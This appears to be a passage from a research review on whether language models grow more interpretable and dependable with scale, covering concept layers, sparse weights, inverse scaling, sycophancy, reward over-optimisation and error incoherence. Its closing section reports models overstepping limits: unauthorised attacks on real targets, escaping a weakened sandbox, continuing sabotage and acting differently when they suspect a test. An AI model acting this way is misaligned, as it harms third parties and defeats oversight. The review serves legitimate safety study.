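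Suppose people can read 80 percent of a small model's 1,000 features and 60 percent of a large model's 10,000. The large model then has more features they can read (6,000 rather than 800), but also more they can't (4,000 rather than 200). The additional readable features help someone looking for information about chemistry in the large model, but the additional unreadable ones make it harder to be sure that the model contains no plan to deceive its users, because they could be part of such a plan.

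The two causes need different remedies. If a larger model is harder to read only because it has more parts, computation and automation can do most of the extra work. Having people test 16 million features at $3.60 per feature would cost about $58 million, but an AI system could do it for far less. If each part becomes harder to read, faster reading will not help much. Researchers would need to find better ways to describe the parts or train models to be readable.

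To tell these apart, researchers would have to apply the same method to models of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same data.

| Measurement | If there is only more to read | If each part is harder to read |
|---|---|---|
| How well an explanation predicts a random feature's activations on new text | About the same at every size | Worse in larger models |
| Reconstruction error with a very large dictionary and enough active entries | Falls to about the same floor | Higher floor in larger models |
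| Circuits for a task that every model can do | More components with familiar roles | Roles that fail more often in new cases |

An average score for random features could still mislead, because a larger model probably has more rare and specific features, which may be harder to explain in a sentence. Researchers should therefore also compare features that every model has, such as one for French text. If these shared features stay readable while the average falls, the new concepts are lowering the average. If the shared features also become harder to explain, something about how larger models store concepts must have changed. Shared features could instead become easier to explain, since wider networks seem to have less interference.

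The measurements so far slightly favour the view that larger models have more parts to read over the view that each part is harder to read. The Pythia circuits give the cleanest comparison. They had more parts in larger models, but the parts' roles stayed recognisable. The image models also fit, because single units became neither clearly easier nor clearly harder to read, but those models were small. The scores for GPT-4's neuron explanations suggest that each part gets harder to read, but a weak explainer or a poor choice of unit could produce the same scores. The dictionary results could support either view until someone repeats the experiments with the number of active entries adjusted to each model.

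None of this evidence covers the strongest current models. OpenAI published its GPT-4 dictionaries in June 2024, and the circuit comparison stops at 2.8 billion parameters. Testing Olah's final prediction, that concepts become alien beyond human level, requires models that exceed people at the task in question and a way to distinguish an alien concept from a badly explained one. One possible test is to train people thoroughly on a feature, with many examples and corrections, and see whether they learn to predict it. If they can predict it but can't put it into words, the feature only lacks a name. If they can't learn to predict it but another AI system can, that would be much better evidence of an alien concept than a low explanation score.

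## Training for interpretable structure instead of waiting for it

Most of the models described so far learned only to predict text or classify images, and any readable structure was a by-product. Zimmermann and colleagues found that more accurate image models were no easier to read, and concluded that developers would have to optimise for readability explicitly. Two companies have since tried this with language models of several sizes. Guide Labs made its models pass their predictions through a layer of named concepts, and OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to zero.

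### A layer of named concepts

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that probes and sparse autoencoders look for an orderly set of concepts that training never required. Their team at Guide Labs instead fixed the concepts before training began.

To build the list of concepts, a language model tagged 44 million short passages from web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code, producing about 14 million different tags. A program grouped tags with similar meanings, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates until about 33,700 concepts remained. Most are topics, but about 80 describe tone and eight cover categories relevant to alignment. A smaller network then labelled each passage of the training text, which totals about 1.5 trillion tokens.

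A language model also wrote the concepts' names, so the team had people check them. Annotators saw only the words most characteristic of a concept, and in 55 percent of their responses they judged the words to form a recognisable idea. For 34 concepts, people then rated several names from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The language model's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, while the names of similar but wrong concepts scored below 3. The model's names are therefore about as good as human ones, though 34 concepts are a small sample of the list.

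The concept layer sits between the last transformer layer and the step that converts activations into token scores. It rewrites the final activations as a sum:

activations = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Each known concept has a learned direction and a strength between 0 and 1. About 101,000 unknown concepts work the same way, but the model learns them without names given in advance. The remainder is the part of the activations that the concepts don't capture. Because a token's score is a weighted sum of the activations, the score splits into the same parts.

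Suppose a model is continuing "The footballer was given a" and the candidates for the next word are "penalty" and "sentence". Football has a strength of 0.9 and criminal law 0.3.

| Part of the score | "penalty" | "sentence" |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 |
| Criminal law | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 |
| Unknown concepts | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Remainder | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.0 |

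If these are the only two candidates, "penalty" has a probability of 88 percent. Removing the football contributions changes the scores to 1.2 and 1.9, and the probability falls to 33 percent. Part of that fall occurs because football had lowered the score of "sentence", so removing it raises that score by 0.9. In a real vocabulary, the same effect can raise the probability of tokens unrelated to the text. To avoid this, Madsen and colleagues subtract a concept only from tokens whose scores it raises. In the example, this would give scores of 1.2 and 1.0, and "penalty" would have a probability of 55 percent.

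The split is exact for any set of concepts, even thousands of random directions, because the remainder makes up the difference. Whether the concepts contribute anything depends on three terms the team added to the prediction loss.

One term penalises the model for detecting the wrong known concepts. The labels apply to whole passages, so this term combines the model's concept strengths for individual tokens. If a concept has strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens, the model's probability that it occurs somewhere in the passage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 78 percent. Another term trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the correct known concepts leave out, which shrinks the remainder. The last term discourages the unknown concepts from repeating information already in the known ones.

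Training also blanks out some of the remainder at random, so that the model cannot depend on it. Early in training, the correct labels often replace the model's predictions of which concepts are present. This makes it harder for the model to encode other information in a concept's strength.

### Whether the cost grows with scale

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models on the same text. Two were ordinary transformers that generate text from left to right, with and without the concept layer. The other two were diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens and can do so in any order within a block of 64. They trained each family at four computation budgets, with several model sizes at each.

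With ten times as much computation, the lowest loss fell by about 13 percent in left-to-right models without the concept layer and 15 percent in those with it. In diffusion models, it fell by 11 percent without the layer and 15 percent with it. So there is no sign that the layer raises loss more as models grow. The team calls the increase in loss a small, fixed offset, but the offset is in the exponents of the scaling laws, so the gap in loss changes with scale, and here it narrows.

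Some of that narrowing comes from the design of the experiment. Every model had the same list of concepts, so the concept layer made up about 89 percent of the smallest model's parameters but only 4 percent of an 8-billion-parameter model's. This put the smallest models at an unusual disadvantage, which makes the larger ones seem to improve faster. In the fitted curves, the loss remaining at unlimited scale is also lower with the concept layer than without it (1.19 against 1.86 in the left-to-right models). A concept layer cannot make text more predictable, so the fits to these small models evidently estimate that limit poorly.

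Most of the range of scale also depends on a single model. The largest computing budget for the small concept models was only 31 times the smallest. The rest of the three orders of magnitude that Madsen and colleagues describe comes from Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of those budgets. Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 nats per token for Steerling-8B. Its actual loss was 2.72, which means it gave the correct token roughly 10 percent less probability than forecast. This is a good forecast so far beyond the small models, and a simpler power law missed by 0.47 nats.

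Comparing Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model without the concept layer would directly measure how much the layer lowers performance at that size. The available comparison is with other developers' open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

| Model | Average on seven tests, before instruction training | Average on six tests, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
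| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B was about 11 percent below the average of the other models before instruction training and about 26 percent below it afterwards. Its training used less computation and included relatively little mathematics and code, so the concept layer may account for little of the gap, but the comparison can't separate these causes. It does show that a model with this constraint can be useful, at about the level of open models from 2023.

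### What the interpretability measures capture

In Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), all four measures of interpretability improved with computation in both kinds of model. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and at keeping known and unknown concepts apart, while more data mainly helped concepts match their names. Guide Labs suggests that a larger representation has more room for concepts and that more data makes their meanings clearer. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to trade one kind of improvement against the other.

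| Measure | Forecast from small models | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting known concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between known and unknown concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Share of the token score that comes from concepts | 92% | 88% |
| Match between a concept's name and the tokens it favours, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.77 |

These forecasts use computation alone. A formula with separate terms for parameters and data fitted the small models better, but it predicted an overlap of 0.62. By that forecast, Steerling-8B did much worse than expected instead of better.

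Most of the measures are close to what the added loss terms reward, so their improvement with scale is less surprising than it would be in an ordinary model. The detection error is also hard to interpret, because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. In a check of the labelling network, passages had about eight labels each. A program that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have an error of about 0.0022, close to Steerling-8B's.

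The share of the score that comes from concepts includes unknown ones, so a model could reach 100 percent without using any named concept. In the football example, the share for "penalty" is 93 percent. The unknown concepts may be particularly hard to name because Madsen and colleagues, to save parameters, confined all 101,000 of these concepts' directions to 256 dimensions, where they overlap far more than they would in the model's full 4,096. The team says the concept layer avoids superposition because each concept has its own learned direction. Researchers no longer have to search for the known directions, but the directions still share space.

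A small remainder can also matter a great deal. When the team trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters and no remainder, its loss was much higher. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25 percent, levelled off at about 31 percent, compared with 36 percent for a similar model with a remainder. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem in other models of this type, which often lose accuracy because a fixed set of concepts misses information the task needs. This is a problem for safety because a plan to deceive users could pass through the unknown concepts or the remainder.

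The match between names and tokens is the most informative of the four measures, because no loss term in the scaling experiment rewarded it directly. A language model measures it by rating how well a concept's name fits the tokens that the concept makes more likely. But a concept can favour the right tokens and still encode more than its name suggests, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept layer also explains only the final step of a prediction. It shows that football raised the score of "penalty", but not how the earlier layers, which are those of an ordinary transformer, determined that football was relevant.

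Having named concepts did not automatically make the model controllable either. The team tried to steer Steerling-8B after its main training by adding a concept's direction to its activations. A language model scored the text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and how well it read. Steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while putting the concept's name and description in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. About a third of the concepts, the less common ones, never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. The team thought this was because the model had never been trained with such additions, so they added a training phase for steering. After this and other changes made at the same time, the steering scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06.

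This fits the view that concepts and control are separate achievements, even when developers build the concepts in. The structure also needed maintenance. The overlap between known and unknown concepts rose sharply in the last third of the main training. Further training reduced it to 1.55, but it rose again to 2.86 after instruction training, even though the penalty on overlap still applied.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

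The OpenAI approach does not require anyone to choose the concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

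They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for each task, they froze as much of the rest of the model as possible at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss. Like the two networks that drew the same skull, these models performed equally well but were organised very differently inside.

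Some of the circuits are simple enough to describe completely. The one for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit decides whether a list in the code is inside another list and so needs two closing brackets. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The description of Chinchilla's attention heads had held up less well in new cases.

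Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and lowered the loss. Suppose 10,000 nonzero weights connect 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons, so that each neuron has ten connections on average. With 4,000 inputs and 4,000 neurons, the same 10,000 weights give each neuron an average of 2.5 connections, and training can select them from 16 times as many possible connections. The wider model can therefore be both more capable and easier to trace.

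So far, training for interpretable structure has worked only in small models. Gao and colleagues could not scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

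One possible way around the cost is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with simple translations between their activations. In an early test, researchers changed how the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to use the other mark. The test covered only two simple tasks. If the method also works for complicated behaviour, a sparse model could help explain a dense model that people use.

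Circuits for 20 chosen tasks might make the model look more interpretable than it is. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested OpenAI's released model without choosing tasks first. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a large sample of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "after an opening quotation mark". To pass, a rule had to account for at least three-quarters of the weight's effect on new text while applying to no more than half of that text.

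In the strictest test, which used ten new samples of text, 15 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable rule, compared with 0.4 percent in Pythia-70M, a dense model. The two models also differ in their training text, so a better comparison is between a sparse and a dense model with the same design and the same training stories. In that pair, 9.6 percent of the sparse model's nonzero weights had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5 percent of the dense model's. This is good independent evidence that sparsity makes a model's parts easier to interpret. But most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule, and a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight does.

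### Scale combined with another goal

Scale helped in both projects, but only alongside a training goal that favoured structure. In one of Guide Labs' experiments, that goal mattered far more than scale. The team trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on at most 30 billion tokens. In one, the correct concept labels kept replacing the model's guesses half the time, and its concepts reached about 3.7 on the five-point scale for matching their names. In the other, training phased the correct labels out completely, and the score stayed near 2.6. The two models were equally capable. Steerling-8B, which had over five times as many parameters and more than 40 times as much data, scored 3.77.

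The two smaller models had the same size and ability, so the result, like that of the butterfly networks of Sheppard and colleagues, is evidence that interpretable structure depends on more than scale. Ordinary models may still gain structure as they grow, but the concept-layer measures cannot test this because an ordinary model has no named directions to score.

Scale also affects how practical it is to train for structure. Madsen and colleagues expect a concept layer with the same list of concepts to take up less than 1 percent of a frontier-size model's parameters. They have not trained a model that large, and a more capable model may need a much longer list. Sparse weights have no such advantage yet, because current hardware and training methods handle dense networks far more efficiently.

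## Whether behaviour becomes more dependable as models grow

Larger language models make fewer mistakes on most tests, but average scores hide some tasks on which they do worse. Researchers call this inverse scaling. It can happen even as loss falls smoothly, because a model that gets better at predicting text can become less useful if that text is wrong.

In an early example, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) found that the largest models were generally the least truthful on 817 questions about common misconceptions. In one family, a model with 6 billion parameters was 17 percent less truthful than one with 125 million. The best model answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people. These results fit the earlier calculation about shared misconceptions.

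The effect of size is probably smaller than it looks. Small models often avoided falsehoods by giving uninformative answers. For about half of the questions, the researchers also tested drafts on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped most of those it got right, which biased the test against large models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at these questions before training on human feedback and much better after it, so most of the improvement came from that training.

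Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, has a similar history. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues gave models questions from imaginary users who first described themselves. More than 90 percent of the time, models with 52 billion parameters gave the answer the user would favour on questions about philosophy and language research. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues found that sycophancy rose as Google's PaLM models grew from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and rose again at 540 billion. They reduced it with a short round of extra training on examples where the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion.

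The Inverse Scaling Prize paid people to find more such tasks. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe eleven of them in *Inverse Scaling*. In one, the model has to end a well-known saying with an unexpected word, and larger models are more likely to give the usual ending instead. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the eleven tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had used about five times as much training computation as the models in the contest. They found that performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks, while on six it fell and then recovered.

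Their explanation is that many of these tasks contain an easier task that distracts from the real one. A small model can do neither, a medium-sized model does the easy one, and a large model can identify the one the user wants. If so, a trend across small models does not reliably predict how large ones will perform. This is true of improving trends as well, since McKenzie and colleagues also found tasks on which performance first rose with size and then fell.

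More recent models can also use more computation on each answer by writing out a chain of reasoning first. This usually helps, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which it makes answers worse. In the simplest, the model has to count a few objects in a question that also contains irrelevant details. Claude models became more distracted the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's reasoning models ignored the distractions better, but relied too much on a question's resemblance to familiar problems. The tasks were designed to expose weaknesses, so they don't show how often longer reasoning makes answers worse in ordinary use.

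### Pushing too hard on a reward model

A model can also become less dependable when developers optimise it too hard for a high score from a reward model, which is called over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this depends on the reward model's size. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its ratings.

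The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. The distance d measures how far this moves the model from its original behaviour, and d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The quality of the chosen answer, as judged by the large reward model, followed

quality = d × (α − β × d)

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly the small model's mistakes catch up. Quality peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The peak is then at a distance of 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers, and the quality there is 1. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak moves to 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and the quality rises to 1.25.

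In the experiments, answer quality peaked later and higher with larger reward models, and α and β changed smoothly with reward model size. Developers can therefore optimise harder against a larger reward model, but there is still a limit. The size of the model that produced the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at about the same distance.

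*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports a less reassuring pattern. Agents in simulated settings, such as traffic control, were given rewards that left out part of what the designers wanted. More capable agents often earned more reward but did worse by the designers' real standard, sometimes with a sudden change in behaviour. This is compatible with the result from Gao, Schulman and Hilton because the rewards had different faults. A small imitation of a large reward model makes errors that a bigger imitation can remove, but a reward that omits something important stays wrong however well the agent learns it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment cannot detect that second kind of fault because it treats the large reward model's ratings as correct by definition.

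### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what kind of error remains as models improve. A capable model might fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or by doing something different and senseless each time. To tell these apart, they gave the same model the same question about 30 times. Squared bias measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the individual answers scatter around that average. Together they make up the error:

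error = bias² + variance

Error incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

One version of the calculation represents each answer to a multiple-choice question as a list of numbers, one per option. If there are four options and the right answer is A, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that picks B gives (0, 1, 0, 0), and its error is the sum of the squared differences, which is 2. The table shows four models that each answer the question ten times.

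| Answers in ten attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 40% |
| A four times; B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

The model that spreads its mistakes over B, C and D has an average answer of (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so its squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. It is wrong six times out of ten, with an error of 2 each time, which makes its average error 1.2. The remaining 0.72 is variance. The model that answers B six times is right equally often, but its mistakes are all the same, so its error incoherence is lower.

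A high error incoherence score can mean that a model is nearly always right. If a model only ever gives one wrong answer to a question, its error incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. The model that is always wrong scores 0 percent, and the most accurate one scores 90 percent.

Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on log probabilities, which gave similar results. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about a model's attitude to things like being switched off. For SWE-bench, they compared which of a program's automated tests each attempt passed.

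The clearest finding is that more of a model's error came from variance on questions that led it to reason for longer and on software tasks that took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared among attempts at the same question, where difficulty is constant. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half of these attempts than in the shorter half, though accuracy was similar.

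Even so, longer reasoning may be a sign of inconsistency rather than its cause, since a model that has gone wrong in one attempt may keep writing because it is stuck. Changing how much reasoning a model is allowed is a better test of cause. When the researchers allowed more, accuracy improved and error incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Allowing more reasoning therefore doesn't seem to make a model less consistent.

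Results on whether larger models make more consistent errors are mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors. On the hardest questions, their error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models also became less consistent on the hardest questions as they grew, but Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

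Ordinary improvement could explain why error incoherence falls with scale on easy questions and rises on hard ones. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 10 of 100 easy questions. It gets each of the other 90 right 90 percent of the time, and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. Its error incoherence is 43 percent. If a larger model still misses the same 10 but gets each of the others right 99 percent of the time, the figure falls to 8 percent. On hard questions, suppose the small model always gives the same wrong answer, while the larger one gets each question right half the time. This partial learning raises the figure from 0 to 50 percent.

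Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend in a simpler experiment, in which they trained transformers with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

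Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper predicts that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026) rejects this conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM points out that larger models were no less coherent in most of the experiments, and that Gemma 3's error incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of MMLU questions. In the imitation experiment, the small models had high bias because they lacked the ability to follow the procedure, which is different from pursuing another goal. RobertM also notes that a model with tiny bias and slightly larger variance would count as highly incoherent, even if it were superhuman.

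A reply on behalf of the research team accepted part of this criticism. It proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had measured, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The version of *The Hot Mess of AI* listed for the ICLR conference uses the term "incoherence", while a later version uses "error-incoherence". *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues separately that the experiments do not settle the conclusion even if one accepts the definition.

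The choice of tasks limits the prediction most. Each of the main tasks had a well-defined target, and Hägele and colleagues believe that none of the models had been trained towards a seriously wrong one. They expect the bias from training towards a wrong target to dominate as other errors shrink. A model trained only to win the approval of a rater who believes that shaving thickens hair would repeat that claim every time, so its error incoherence on that question would be zero.

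Inconsistent errors are also easier to reduce. Averaging E attempts divides the variance by E but doesn't change the bias, as the researchers confirmed with up to 32 attempts by o4-mini. In the table, averaging nine attempts by the model with scattered mistakes would cut its error from 1.2 to 0.56. But an agent can't average nine attempts at sending a payment or deleting a file, and a long task gives it many opportunities to do something irreversible.

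### Preferences that become more consistent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Utility Engineering* that models become more coherent with scale, which at first seems to contradict *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They had 18 open and 5 proprietary models choose between pairs of events, usually asking each question ten times, with the options in both orders.

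Preferences form a cycle if a model prefers a kayak to a horse, the horse to a flat in New York, and the flat to the kayak. If a model's preferences were random, a quarter of all sets of three options would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent did. Larger models also chose more decisively.

The researchers then tried to summarise each model's choices with a utility, a number for how much it values each event. They allowed for some randomness by giving every event x an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

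Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 0, the horse 1 and the flat 2, each with a variance of 0.5. The model chooses the horse over the kayak 84 percent of the time and the flat over the kayak 98 percent of the time. Utilities of this kind predicted choices more accurately in larger models, and probes could recover them better from larger models' activations.

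This example shows why the two studies don't conflict. The model's majority preferences contain no cycle, yet it picks the kayak over the horse in 16 percent of attempts. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's typical choices fit together across questions, while Hägele and colleagues measured what share of a model's error came from variation among its repeated answers to the same question. The results agree where the measurements are most similar, with larger models more decisive about preferences and more consistent on easy questions. Error incoherence rose with size mainly on questions that require long reasoning, and choosing between a kayak and a horse doesn't require it.

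The two groups of researchers would even interpret the same behaviour differently. When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 one question about being disconnected, its answer switched between A and B in almost every attempt. They present this as an extreme case of incoherence. Mazeika and colleagues' method would record a choice near 50–50, which fits coherent preferences in which the model is indifferent between A and B.

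Mazeika and colleagues make larger claims about what the models value. They calculate from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also asked models to rate futures in which the models' own preferences had been reversed. Larger models rated these futures lower when the original preference was strong, which the researchers interpret as a sign that larger models are less willing to accept changes to their values. They add that this does not show that current models resist such changes.

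These claims depend on a test that forced models to choose A or B. Some models always chose A, or always chose B, when they had no clear preference. Mazeika and colleagues count this as indifference, because averaging over both orders of the options made the utilities fit better. But averaging would also improve the fit if the model just had a habit of choosing A, so the better fit doesn't show that the model was indifferent. The test also didn't allow the answer that all lives are equal, so small accidental tendencies could add up to a striking exchange rate between lives.

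*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a more general reason for caution. In surveys of cultural values, leading models' preferences changed with the format of the question, and small changes of method could alter a study's conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and its smaller version with several variations, including seven languages and different labels for the options, and report that each model's utilities were highly correlated across them. The overall order of preferences is therefore better supported than any particular exchange rate.

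It is also unclear how much of the coherence comes from size, because many of the trends compare models by MMLU score rather than size, and all the models had been trained to act as assistants. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest utility a little over 60 percent of the time, so the utilities are only a partial guide to behaviour. Extra training can also change the utilities. After a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was trained towards the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, it agreed with the assembly on 91 percent of new questions, up from 73 percent.

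### Incidents and tests in 2026

Evidence about the newest systems comes mostly from comparing successive commercial models. These models differ in training as well as size, and they increasingly detect when they are being tested. A change in test results can therefore come from size, training or the measurement.

The most serious case arose when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 attempts (21 percent). With so few attempts, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 percent.

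Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

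Neither investigation isolates the effect of size. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Greater ability presumably made the attacks more effective, but it doesn't explain why the model was willing to attempt them. Training that rewards completing tasks plausibly caused that willingness, though these findings don't prove it.

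Later models did much better in a related test. In November, Anthropic reported how often its models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5, so a more capable model evidently doesn't have to do this more often.

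According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better in the recreated security exercise, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of being tested.

Two measurements of test awareness in Mythos 5.2 gave very different results. In the first, discussed by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during an automated audit. In 43 percent of conversations, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the second, reported in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it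 might be in an alignment evaluation.

How much of the improvement test awareness could explain depends on how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test. As a rough calculation, suppose it has the same tendencies as Mythos 5, but never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 43 percent of the time, it would still leave in 22 percent of scenarios, far more than the 3.1 percent observed, so most of the improvement would have to come from training. If it suspects a test 96 percent of the time, it would leave in 1.6 percent, and awareness alone could explain the whole improvement.

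The calculation probably exaggerates the second possibility, because a model that considers that it might be in a test may not change what it does. The two figures also come from different tests, and neither comes from the sandbox scenarios. The size of the problem depends on how much the suspicion changes behaviour, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of this. Until someone measures it, the drop from 39 to 3.1 percent is good evidence of better behaviour in tests but weaker evidence of it in use.

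Other comparisons also show that dependability does not consistently rise or fall with capability. UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, that model matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many tests. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, and it was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. Both results could be explained by a general shift towards helpfulness, which developers control largely through training.

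People can partly make up for undependable behaviour by monitoring it, commonly by having one model read another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. The trend is across successive frontier models, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of training.

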